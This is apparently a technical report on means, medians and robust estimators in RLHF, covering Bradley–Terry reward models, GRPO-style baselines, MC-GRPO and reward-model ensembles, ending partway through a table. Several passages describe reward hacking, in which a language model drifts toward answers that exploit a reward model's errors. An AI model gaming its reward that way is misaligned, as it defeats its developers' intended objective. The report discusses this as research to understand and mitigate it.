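# Means, medians and robust estimators as central values for reward models and preference data

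## Central values, outliers and where training uses them

A central value is a single number or vector chosen to represent a set of them. The arithmetic mean is the usual choice, and the median is the best-known alternative. Robust statistics, the field that studies how such methods behave when some of the data are bad, has added many others since the 1960s. Training a language model on human preferences uses central values at several points, usually the mean. Whether the mean is a good choice depends on what the bad data look like and what the central value is used for.

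### From human comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to fit a language model to what people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pipeline in statistical terms. A developer starts with a model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. These choices then have to become numbers. The common bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer has an unobserved reward r and that

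P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer with a lead of 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, and one with a lead of 3 about 95%. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, and comparisons can't determine the rewards' absolute level, however many are collected. A reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a single score. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula.

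In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model is only an approximation, so the language model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the expected reward. This penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language model's distribution over answers has moved from where it started.

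Several steps in this pipeline combine many values into one. In some reinforcement learning algorithms, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts a baseline, typically the group's mean reward, from each answer's reward. Developers who don't trust any single reward model may train several, and must then combine their scores. The Bradley–Terry fit also pools many annotators' choices into one reward function. If 70% of the choices favour answer A over B, A's fitted reward is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This gap is the same whether every annotator chooses A 70% of the time or 70% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B.

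The fourth place is inside the network, where researchers average activations, the vectors that a model computes as it processes text. They add the difference between two such averages (a steering vector) back into the model to change its behaviour. These vectors are long, and according to Liu and colleagues, the representation that feeds a reward score has 4,096 entries in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) estimates means of language model embeddings in settings where the dimensions may outnumber the data points. Medians of vectors raise further difficulties, so this report covers the rules for single numbers first.

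### What counts as contamination

The standard model of bad data goes back to a 1964 paper by the statistician Peter Huber. The data come from a mixture

(1−η)P + ηQ,

where P is the distribution one wants to summarise, Q is any other distribution whatever, and η is the contamination fraction. Points from P are inliers and points from Q are outliers. This is a definition by origin. A point from Q may land in the middle of the data, where it does little harm and nobody could pick it out, while a point far from everything else may be a perfectly good draw from P.

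*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) mostly uses a harsher model than Huber's, in which an adversary inspects the finished sample of n points and replaces any ηn of them. Unlike Huber's adversary, which can only add points and does so without seeing the inliers, this one can also remove inliers, for instance by replacing the lowest scores with high ones. A guarantee against the worst replacement covers data-entry mistakes and a badly specified model as well as deliberate poisoning.

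More data cannot eliminate the error that contamination causes. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why for Gaussian data. If two Gaussians have means that differ by an amount proportional to η, one can choose a contaminating distribution Q for each so that the two mixtures are identical. Even an infinite sample then cannot determine which mean is correct, so no estimator can avoid some error of order η, including in Huber's milder model.

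### Influence, breakdown and efficiency

The influence function measures how much one added data point shifts an estimate, depending on where the point lies. Write T(F) for the value that a rule gives on a whole distribution F, and δₓ for a distribution with all its mass at x. Then

IF(x) = lim (ε→0) [T((1−ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε.

The influence function of the mean is x − μ, where μ is the mean of F, and its size grows without limit as x moves away from μ. For the median of a standard Gaussian, the influence function is about +1.25 for every x above the centre and −1.25 for every x below, so a score of 1,000 has the same influence on the median as a score of 2.

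The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is 1/n, which tends to zero as the sample grows, while for the median it tends to 1/2. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) gives 1/2 as the ceiling for any translation-equivariant rule, meaning one whose output moves by b when every data point moves by b. Past that share, the bad data are the majority and could be a shifted copy of the good data. Conventions differ in small samples. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) uses the largest share of bad data that cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far, which for the median is two points in five, or three in eight. Under the definition used here, the median of five points has a breakdown point of 3/5.

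Robust estimators lose some accuracy on clean data. Efficiency measures how much, by dividing the variance of the best estimator by the variance of the estimator being used. On Gaussian data the best estimator is the mean, and the median's efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%, so the median of 100 clean scores is roughly as accurate as the mean of 64. This efficiency can be derived from the influence function, because in large samples n times an estimator's variance equals its average squared influence. For a standard Gaussian, that average is 1.2533² = π/2 for the median and 1 for the mean.

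### The rules at work on five scores

Suppose five scores come in as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100.

| Rule | Loss it minimises | Breakdown point in large samples | Value for 1, 2, 3, 4, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum of squared deviations | 0 | 22 |
| Median | Sum of absolute deviations | 1/2 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, one score off each end | None so simple | Share cut from each end | 3 |
| Huber's estimator, c = 1.5 | Squared up to a threshold, linear beyond | 1/2 | 3.06 |
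| Median of means, three blocks | None so simple | Half the number of blocks, divided by n | 2 to 4, depending on the split |
| Hodges–Lehmann estimator | Sum of absolute deviations from pairwise averages | 0.29 | 3 |

The mean of 22 is not near any of the scores because it minimises squared deviations. A central value of 3 would give a loss of 97², or 9,409, from the last score and 6 from all the others together, so the minimum lies well above 3. With absolute deviations, moving up from 3 increases the distance to three scores and reduces it to at most two, so the total loss rises no matter how far away the fifth score is.

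A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the smallest and largest values and averages the rest. Dropping one score from each end here gives (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. In a small set, a low trimming share may remove nothing. Ten per cent of five scores is half a score, which rounds down to zero, so the 10% trimmed mean of these data is the plain mean, 22.

Huber's estimator needs a measure of spread. The standard deviation is unsuitable because it is 43.6 for these scores, almost entirely due to the 100. A robust substitute is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the scores' distances from their own median, multiplied by 1.4826 to match the standard deviation on Gaussian data. Here the distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 97, and their median is 1, so the MAD is 1.48. The MAD has the same breakdown point as the median, but Park and colleagues put its efficiency on Gaussian data at only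 37%.

The choice of spread measure also affects outlier detection. A common test flags any point more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) applies it to five length measurements, one of which has a misplaced decimal point (63.1 instead of 6.31). The wrong value scores only 1.79, so the test misses it. The 100 in the present example also scores 1.79, which is about the maximum for five points, because no score among n points can exceed (n−1)/√n. The test therefore can't flag anything with fewer than nine points. The 100 scores about 65 when its distance is measured from the median in units of the MAD.

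With a spread in hand, Huber's rule treats deviations up to a threshold k as the mean does and larger ones as the median does. Each point pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance, but never harder than k. Taking k as 1.5 times the MAD, or 2.22, the estimate m solves

(1−m) + (2−m) + (3−m) + (4−m) + 2.22 = 0,

so m is 3.06, and it would still be 3.06 if the last score were a million. On clean Gaussian data this rule is about 96% efficient when the spread is known, which makes the median's 64% look expensive. The breakdown point does not suffer. A formula in Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, implies a value of 1/2, and the reasoning is a tug of war: to drag the estimate off to infinity, m bad points pulling with force k must outweigh n−m good points pulling back with force k, which takes at least half the sample.

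The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, the median of all pairwise averages, strikes a similar bargain, with an efficiency of 95% and a breakdown point of 0.29.

Median of means splits the data at random into K blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the averages. With one block it is the mean, and with n blocks it is the median. The result can depend on the split. In one example with five scores, the fifteen ways to split them into blocks of two, two and one give results from 2 to 4. The breakdown point is low because one outlier can distort a whole block's average. With 100 scores in five blocks, three outliers in different blocks can distort the estimate.

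Median of means is useful for data with heavy tails and no contamination, where the extremes are genuine and the mean is the quantity wanted. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (Liu and Roberts, 2026) compares how many samples are enough to bring an estimate within δ of the true mean, knowing only that the variance is at most σ². For a 99.9% probability of success, its bounds require 1,000σ²/δ² samples with the ordinary mean and about 228σ²/δ² with median of means. For 95%, they require 20σ²/δ² with the ordinary mean and 100σ²/δ² with median of means. These sample sizes are sufficient, and either estimator may do better in practice, but the bounds favor median of means only when failures must be very rare.

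### How far bad data can move a median

A breakdown point of 1/2 gives no indication of what 10% contamination does. For the median of a standard Gaussian one can work it out exactly. The worst Q puts all its mass to the right, anywhere beyond the new median m. Then only inliers lie to the left of m, and they make up 90% of the data, so

0.9 Φ(m) = 0.5,

where Φ(m) is the share of a standard Gaussian below m. This gives Φ(m) = 0.556 and m ≈ 0.14. One tenth of the data, placed as harmfully as possible, moves the median by about a seventh of a standard deviation. The same equation gives 0.32 at 20% contamination and 0.97 at 40%, after which the shift grows without bound as η approaches one half. Huber showed in 1964 that no equivariant location rule has a smaller worst shift than the median, a result that Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*,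 take as the starting point for work on many dimensions.

An adversary who can also remove inliers can shift the median further. If the adversary moves the lowest tenth of the data far to the right, the median m satisfies Φ(m) − 0.1 = 0.5 and rises to 0.25.

With 10% contamination, outliers on one side can bias the median by up to 0.14 standard deviations. The random error in the median of n clean Gaussian scores is about 1.25/√n standard deviations, which falls to 0.14 at around 80 scores. Beyond that, the bias can be the larger problem, and more data from the same source will not reduce it. The mean is sometimes safer. If the outliers all sit one standard deviation out, they move the mean by 0.1 and the median by the full 0.14. The median has the smaller bias once they lie more than about 1.4 standard deviations out.

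Ke and Avella Medina generalise this sort of question to actual samples. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that must change to move an estimate by a given amount. For the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, 100, changing one score can move the result by at most 1. But if the 1 and the 2 both become 1,000, the median rises from 3 to 100. By the classical definition the median has not broken down, because its shift is bounded, but for anyone using the number it has. The sample already contained one extreme value, so fewer changes were needed to move the median this far.

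### Different rules estimate different things

A rule's target quantity is the property of the whole population that its output approaches as the data grow. So far the inliers have been symmetric, so the mean and median of P coincide and every rule has the same target. On skewed data the targets differ. For example, an uncontaminated exponential distribution with mean 1 has many small values and a long right tail. As the data grow, the sample median approaches 0.69, a mean with 10% trimmed from each end approaches 0.83, and median of means with blocks of ten approaches about 0.97. More data would not remove these differences from the mean, but bigger blocks would bring median of means closer to 1.

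Using the median instead of the mean can change which option looks best. If one way of answering earns rewards of 0, 0 and 10 and another earns 1, 1 and 1, the first has the higher mean and the second the higher median. Choosing a rule is therefore partly choosing a goal, and a developer who replaces a mean with a median for robustness may unintentionally change the objective. Liu and Roberts state that, for optimisation, the target quantity needs to rank the candidates in the same order as the true objective does.

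They also study a case where the median is clearly the better choice. Each evaluation of a function returns the correct value with a probability above one half, and otherwise a fixed wrong value, so the median's target is the correct value. In their experiments 20% of evaluations fail and return −10,000, so the mean's target is 80% of the correct value minus 2,000. This target still ranks the candidates correctly because they all fail at the same rate, but the estimates are extremely noisy. If failures were more common for some candidates than for others, the mean's ranking could also be wrong. In the experiments, the median did substantially better when the optimiser used a fixed number of repeats per point, but it could lose this advantage when the optimiser varied the number of repeats. Under ordinary Gaussian noise, the mean, median, trimmed mean and median of means performed about equally.

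We know that the −10,000s in that experiment are failures, but we seldom know the cause of an outlier in real data. A score of 100 among 1, 2, 3 and 4 might be a software fault, in which case it carries no information and is best discarded. It might instead be a correct score for an exceptionally good answer, and then a rule that limits its influence would obscure the most interesting fact in the data. Or it might be the only visible member of a small cluster, such as scores from annotators who judge by a different standard from the rest.

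No formula can distinguish faulty scores from genuine extremes using the scores alone. Suppose 99% of a large set of scores are 0 and 1% are 10. The true mean is 0.1 if the tens are genuine and 0 if they are glitches, but the data are the same either way. Diakonikolas and Kane show more generally that if a fraction η of the scores may be corrupted, and we know only that the standard deviation of the genuine scores is at most σ, an error of order σ√η is unavoidable. This is because an adversary can always imitate or erase a tail containing that fraction of the scores. In the example, σ is close to 1 and η is 0.01, so σ√η is about 0.1, the full difference between the two possible means. Better guarantees need assumptions about the distribution of genuine scores, such as Gaussian tails, and these have to come from knowledge of how the scores arose.

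Clusters raise a different problem, because their members are valid data but one central value may not suit them all. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the brightness of 47 stars in one cluster against their surface temperature. Most lie in an upward-sloping band, but four giant stars lie far from it. Ordinary least squares, which minimises squared deviations as the mean does, fits a line that slopes down. A robust fit slopes up, following the band, and the giants lie far from the line. Their measurements are correct, but the giants belong to a different population. Whether they count as outliers depends on whether P was meant to describe the main band or all the stars, and whoever summarises the data has to decide that before choosing a rule.

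## The baseline reward in group-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often needs a central value for a very small set of numbers, the rewards of a few answers to one prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, uses the mean of those rewards as a baseline. Training makes answers with rewards above the baseline more probable and answers with rewards below it less probable. The baseline therefore determines which answers get reinforced, and in a group of four or eight answers, a single outlying reward can move it a lot.

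### From rewards to an update

For each prompt, the current model writes G answers, typically between 4 and 16. A reward model or an automatic checker gives answer i a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes the group's mean reward r̄ and standard deviation s, and gives each answer the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The update raises or lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to it. Because several updates may reuse the same answers, the algorithm also tracks ρ, the ratio of a token's probability under the updated model to its probability when the answer was written. It maximises the average of

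min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−α, 1+α)A),

usually minus the Kullback–Leibler penalty. With α at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage has nothing more to gain once it is 20% more probable. The clipping limits the ratio and not the advantage, so an answer with an advantage of 40 still pulls forty times as hard as an answer with an advantage of 1 until the ratio reaches its limit.

Some developers skip the division by the standard deviation, s. *AIS* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with quantised models, omits it because s differs between prompts and so biases training. For pass/fail rewards, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that the contrast between successful and failed answers gets a weight of p(1−p) without the division and √(p(1−p)) with it, where p is the prompt's success rate. A prompt that the model solves 2% of the time therefore has 8% of the weight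 of a 50% prompt without the division and 28% with it.

Suppose five answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 5. The mean is 1.28, so four of the five have negative advantages and training makes them less probable. With the median, 0.4, as the baseline, the answer that earned 0.5 has a positive advantage. The median may be the better baseline if the 5 is a reward model's mistake, because the mean would then penalise what could be the best answer in the group. If the 5 is genuine, the model can do far better than 0.5, and making that answer less probable is reasonable.

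### One extreme reward in the group

Dividing by the standard deviation creates a further problem. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, work out what happens as one reward grows without limit. In a group of 8, raise one reward by a huge amount Δ. The mean rises by Δ/8, which leaves the extreme reward about 7Δ/8 above it and the others about Δ/8 below. The standard deviation grows to about √7Δ/8. The Δ cancels, so the extreme answer's advantage approaches √7, or 2.65, and every other answer's approaches −1/√7, or −0.38. (This is the same ceiling that defeated the outlier test in the previous section, with a standard deviation that divides by G instead of G − 1.)

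Differences among the other seven answers nearly vanish, because each difference is divided by the same very large standard deviation. If the extreme reward is 1,000, a gap of 0.1 between two ordinary rewards becomes a gap of 0.0003 in advantage. If the extreme reward is very negative instead, the signs reverse, and the other seven answers all get an advantage of +0.38, however bad they are.

GRPO gives these same advantages when rewards are 0 or 1 and one answer in eight is correct. This does no harm, because the seven wrong answers all have the same reward. With graded rewards, one extremely high score makes GRPO treat the group almost as if it had one correct answer and seven equally wrong ones, so the ranking among those seven is mostly lost.

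Swapping the mean for a median doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues prove a dilemma for any rule that subtracts a robust centre from the raw rewards and divides by a common scale. If the scale stays bounded, the extreme answer's advantage grows without limit. If the scale grows fast enough to prevent that, the other answers' advantages shrink to zero. Both outcomes are visible in the five-answer example:

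| Reward | Mean, standard deviation (GRPO) | Median, root mean square | Median, MAD | Median, bounded distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.58 | −0.10 | −2 | −0.44 |
| 0.3 | −0.53 | −0.05 | −1 | −0.22 |
| 0.4 | −0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.42 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.23 | 46 | 2.17 |

The second rule divides by the root mean square distance from the median. It corrects the sign for the 0.5 answer, but the gap between the advantages of the 0.2 and 0.5 answers is 0.15, slightly less than GRPO's 0.16. The third divides by the median absolute deviation (without the factor of 1.4826), which keeps the ordinary answers apart but gives the suspect one an advantage of 46. The last rule passes each distance u through u/√(1+u²) before scaling. Small distances barely change and no distance can exceed 1, so the gap is 0.66 and the top advantage stays near 2. *Adaptive Robust Estimator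 for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the batch mean with a robust centre but still divides by a batch-wide scale. If that scale is the ordinary standard deviation, the dilemma applies there too.

The bounded rule is a simplified version of one half of Li and colleagues' RoVR-GSPO. Their full version finds its centre with a form of median of means that uses a Huber-like centre for each block and adds a correction to recover some efficiency. They tested it on 5,000 saved groups of 16 answers, moving one reward per group by 16 standard deviations of the whole reward stream, over 100 times the typical spread within a group. GRPO's formula kept 3.6% of the original contrast among the untouched answers. A robust centre with a non-robust scale kept 3.5%, although the centre hardly moved. Bounding the distances as well kept 52%.

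The evidence from actual training is weaker. RoVR-GSPO had a higher average score than GSPO, the method it modifies, in all 20 combinations of two models, two kinds of reward and five mathematics benchmarks. GSPO is a relative of GRPO that weights whole answers instead of tokens, and RoVR-GSPO makes both the rewards and those weights robust. When Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately on one model, robust weights raised the average score by 2.2 points and robust rewards by 1.0, compared with 4.0 for both together. Two thirds of the 1.0-point gain comes from AIME 2025, a contest with 30 problems, where the improvement amounts to one more problem solved. So bounded distances clearly protect a group from a planted outlier, but it is much less clear that ordinary training has enough outliers for this to matter.

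### MC-GRPO: a median for small groups

In *MC-GRPO*, released in January, Kim (2026) makes a different case for the median. With only a few answers per prompt, the baseline is noisy, so an answer can land on the wrong side of it and training pushes it the wrong way, which Kim calls a sign flip. To measure how often this happens, Kim generated 128 answers to each of 250 prompts and treated the sign of an advantage computed from all 128 as correct. Kim then counted how often the sign differed when the advantage was computed from random subsets of 2, 4 and 8 answers. In all three model-dataset pairings, flips were most common in subsets of 2 and 4, and less common with a median baseline than with a mean.

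That result is a little puzzling, because on Gaussian rewards the median is noisier than the mean and should cause more flips. The usual median of two rewards is also their mean, so the baselines should tie in subsets of two, yet Kim reports some of the largest improvements there. Kim does not state which convention for the median produced these improvements, or how the flip count treats advantages of exactly zero.

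A second experiment tested whether sign flips do harm. Kim trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, on GSM8K's grade-school maths problems with groups of 8, and reversed the sign of a random share of the advantages. Accuracy fell steadily as the share rose, and reversing 5% lowered it by about 4 points. This probably overstates the harm from natural flips, because a noisy baseline flips the answers closest to it, which have small advantages, whereas random reversal affects the best and worst answers as often as the middling ones.

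MC-GRPO changes little in the algorithm. The model writes G + 1 answers, so when G is even, the group has a single middle reward. Each answer's advantage is its distance from the median divided by the MAD. The median answer has an advantage of zero, so Kim leaves it out and the update still uses G answers. The extra answer adds little training time because computing gradients takes most of it. With G = 4, training took 2,561 seconds instead of 2,383.

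These are the accuracies for Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, in per cent:

| Answers in the update | GRPO | GRPO with an extra answer | MC-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.90 | 79.68 | 83.54 |
| 4 | 81.34 | 80.36 | 84.01 |
| 8 | 84.53 | 83.25 | 84.60 |

The middle column is a control in which the model writes one extra answer, the baseline remains the mean, and the answer with the smallest advantage is dropped. Extra sampling alone therefore doesn't explain the gain at G = 4. The G = 2 row is less certain, because Kim reports four answers for MC-GRPO in the main results but three in the control comparison, with the same accuracy of 83.54. If four is right, the control had one fewer answer than MC-GRPO.

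MC-GRPO did better in every comparison across five pairings of models and datasets and three group sizes, usually by more in small groups. Kim reports no spread across training runs, so the small differences mean little individually, but their consistency is some evidence of a benefit. Some of the supporting results are weaker. After training with G = 2, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more problems out of 30. Kim describes the numbers from a test with combined accuracy and format rewards as placeholders in the caption, so they aren't evidence.

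### Rewards with only two values

Kim describes the median as protection against outlier rewards. However, the accuracy rewards in these experiments are 0 or 2 on one dataset and 0, 1.5 or 2 on the other, so an outlier like the 5 in the earlier example cannot occur.

Scaling by the MAD also fails when rewards take only two values. In a group of odd size, the median is the reward that most answers received, so more than half of the distances from it are zero and the MAD is zero too. Kim adds ε to the denominator to prevent division by zero. With rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the correct answer's advantage is then 1/ε, which would be 10,000 if ε were 0.0001. Both wrong answers have an advantage of zero, so even after one is left out, only one of the remaining two answers affects the update. Kim gives neither a value for ε nor a special rule for this case.

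If the MAD were zero in every group, the damage might be limited. All advantages would share the factor 1/ε, which AdamW would largely cancel by rescaling the gradients, although the Kullback–Leibler penalty would become negligible. With three possible rewards, the MAD can be zero in some groups but not others, so this rescaling no longer solves the problem. A group with rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2 has an MAD of 0.5 and advantages of −3, 0 and 1. A group with rewards of 0, 0 and 2 has an MAD of zero and an advantage of 2/ε for the last response, which would far outweigh the first group's advantages. The code may well handle an MAD of zero differently from the printed formula.

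Kim also tested the median in DR-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by a scale. With Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the median raised accuracy from 79.15% to 85.36% with 2 answers, from 83.24% to 86.35% with 4 and from 84.68% to 87.33% with 8. The median version also appears not to divide by the MAD. If so, these tests are better evidence for the median than the headline results.

Pass/fail rewards have no outliers, but a median baseline still affects training. Decugis and colleagues show that with this baseline, training uses only the successes when at most half of the answers pass, and only the failures otherwise. In *Quantile Advantage Estimation*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) make this threshold adjustable by using the K-quantile of the group's rewards as the baseline. With K = 0.4, training reinforces successes on prompts with a success rate of up to 60% and suppresses failures on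 easier ones. After tuning K, they found that about 80% of answers had zero advantage, and accuracy still improved.

Wu and colleagues also describe their baseline as protection from reward outliers, but this description seems wrong. One correct answer among seven failures is rare but not contaminated, and it is the most useful answer for training. Experiments on programming problems by Decugis and colleagues suggest another reason the switch might work. Emphasising successes made the model's answers less varied, and Decugis and colleagues recommend doing it only where success rates are low. Emphasising failures brought quick early gains that later faded. A median baseline automatically emphasises successes only on prompts with low success rates, but it also emphasises failures on every easy prompt from the start of training.

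### What the baseline does to the gradient

The policy gradient is the average of (r(y) − b)∇log π(y) over answers y that the model might write, where r(y) is the reward for y, b is the baseline and π(y) is the probability of y. If b doesn't depend on y, subtracting it doesn't change this average, because probabilities sum to 1 and the average of ∇log π(y) is therefore zero. The baseline's only purpose is to reduce noise in estimates of the gradient.

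A group mean does depend on y, since it includes that answer's own reward. The effect is simple:

rᵢ − r̄ = (1 − 1/G)(rᵢ − mean of the other rewards).

Before any division by s, the average gradient therefore points in the right direction but is too small, by an eighth in a group of 8 and by half in a group of 2. A lower learning rate would have the same effect.

The median distorts the gradient less conveniently than the mean does, because the distortion depends on the reward. In a group of three with continuous rewards, an answer with reward r is the median, and gets no credit, when r falls between the other two rewards. This has probability 2F(1−F), where F is the share of the model's answers that earn less than r. On average, training then follows a transformed reward with slope 1 − 2F(1−F). The slope is 1/2 for a typical reward and approaches 1 at the extremes, while the mean gives 2/3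 everywhere. A median baseline in a tiny group therefore gives extreme rewards relatively more weight, the opposite of what a robust method is meant to do. The distortion shrinks as groups grow, and with nine answers the slope ranges from 0.73 to 1. With pass/fail rewards, the expected direction for each prompt is still correct, and only the weight on the prompt changes.

Computing each answer's baseline from the other answers' rewards removes the distortion, whether the baseline is a mean or a median. Li and colleagues prove this for any such leave-one-out baseline. If the scale also leaves out the answer's own reward, each prompt's gradient keeps its direction, though prompts may get different weights.

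Training with a leave-one-out median as the baseline still maximizes the mean reward, not the median reward. If one answer in a hundred gets an erroneous reward of 1,000, training will therefore still push the model toward that answer. A robust baseline keeps the outlier from distorting the other answers' advantages, but limiting the outlier's own effect on training requires a bound on the reward or the advantage.

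### Thresholds and subgroups

Any baseline taken from the group can reinforce a bad answer when the rest of the group is worse. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge which of two solutions was correct. One wrong judgement received a reward of −1 in a group with a mean of −1.125, so its advantage under GRPO was +0.125 before scaling. In one early batch, 18% of the answers were failures with positive advantages. CoRPO's baseline is the group mean or a fixed correctness threshold, whichever is higher. With the threshold at 0, the same wrong judgement has an advantage of −1.

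GRPO still raises the expected reward here, because it moves probability from answers worth −2 to answers worth −1. CoRPO lowers the probability of both kinds, which frees probability for answers that the group may not contain. The measured differences are small. After training on coding, CoRPO scored 65.5% on coding against 67.1% for GRPO, and 61.7% on mathematics against 60.2%. After training on mathematics, it was 1.5 points behind on mathematics and 0.2 points ahead on coding. The validation sets have only 196 and 157 examples, so 1.5 points is about three examples.

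A median baseline can change sharply when one answer changes, if the group's rewards form two clusters of similar size. Suppose five answers earn 0.2 and four earn 0.8, perhaps because they use different methods. The median is 0.2 and the mean is 0.47. If one of the five had used the better method and earned 0.8, the median would be 0.8, but the mean would be only 0.53.

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, keep the mean and adjust it for each subgroup:

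baseline = group mean + λ(subgroup mean − group mean).

With λ = 0, the baseline is the same as GRPO's. With λ = 1, each answer is compared only with its own subgroup, as in the earlier method Stratified GRPO. Negative values of λ favour answers from the better subgroups. Suppose 6 of 8 answers succeed with strategy A and 2 of 8 with strategy B. The group mean is 0.5, and with λ = 0.3 the baselines are 0.575 for A and 0.425 for B, so a success with B gets more credit. With λ = −0.3 the baselines swap, so a success with A gets more credit.

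They trained two models on mathematics, prompting each answer with one of four strategies per problem. Compared with λ = 0, λ = −0.3 raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 3.8 and 2.6 points, and λ = 0.3 raised it by 1.3 and 1.4. Assigning each offset to the wrong subgroup gave worse results than λ = 0, so the gains depend on matching offsets to their subgroups. But prompting with strategies itself made training worse, so λ = −0.3 gained less over plain GRPO. The share solved in 16 attempts rose by 1.7 points on one model and 0.5 on the other, and on the second model single-attempt accuracy fell by 2 points. Each subgroup mean is also calculated from only eight answers, and its standard error, up to 0.18, can exceed the difference the mean is meant to capture.

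### Rewards centred on reference answers

A baseline can also come from outside the group, such as the rewards of reference answers to the same prompt. In GRPO, subtracting a reference reward from every answer's reward has no effect by itself, because the group mean falls by the same amount. The reference matters only if it replaces the group mean or if a nonlinear function is applied after the subtraction.

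*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a nonlinear method called Preference As Reward. It rewards a new answer with the average of σ(r − r_ref) over several reference answers, where r and r_ref are the reward model's scores for the new answer and a reference, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. This average is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference. It can't exceed 1, and it changes fastest when the new answer and the references have similar scores.

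With a single reference reward of 0.4, the five rewards from the earlier example become 0.45, 0.475, 0.5, 0.525 and 0.99. Under GRPO's formula, the gap in advantage between the worst answer and the second best grows from 0.16 to 0.37. This transformation bounds the outlier, but the second-best answer is still below the group mean, so its advantage still has the wrong sign. The transformation would also give nearly the same value to genuine rewards of 5 and 50.

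If the logistic function were a step function, the reward would be the share of reference answers that score below the new one, which is its quantile among them. A developer could also use a quantile of the reference rewards as the baseline, such as the 90th percentile of 100 answers from the starting model. New answers don't change this baseline, so it leaves the average gradient unbiased and outliers in the group can't affect it. At first about nine in ten new answers score below it, but after enough training nearly all may score above it. The baseline then does little to reduce noise unless the developer draws new reference answers as the model improves.

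## Combining the scores of several reward models

A good baseline can keep one wrong reward from distorting the rest of a group, but it can't correct that reward. Some developers therefore train several reward models, known together as an ensemble, and combine each answer's scores into one. These scores are another small set of numbers that needs a central value. However, training steers the language model towards whatever answers the combined score overrates.

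### Why developers train several reward models

Retraining a reward model changes its scores. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings (*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, 2025), and the ten gave widely varying scores to one short answer about who created Superman. Reward models can have similar average accuracy and still disagree about individual responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023). The 25 largest models for summarising Reddit posts picked the preferred summary in 71.4% of validation pairs on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they made the same choice 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't.

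Picking the highest-scoring of n answers, or best-of-n, is the simplest way to optimise against a reward model. Suppose 64 answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The winner is then the answer with the largest positive error, and its score is about 2.3σ too high. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the largest reward models gave unselected summaries an average score of 0.67 and their own best-of-64 choices 2.88. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave those choices 2.35, so about a quarter of the apparent gain was specific to the model that chose them. If the search goes on long enough, true quality may fall while the reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

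### Four rules and three answers

The usual rules for combining K scores are the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. The table applies them to three answers, with λ = 0.5. One reward model badly overrates answer A, and another badly underrates answer C.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
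|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | −1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, 9 | 1.24 | −0.6 | −1 | −6.31 |
| B (good) | 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.4 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| C (good) | −7, 0.8, 1, 1.2, 1.4 | −0.52 | 1 | −7 | −5.79 |

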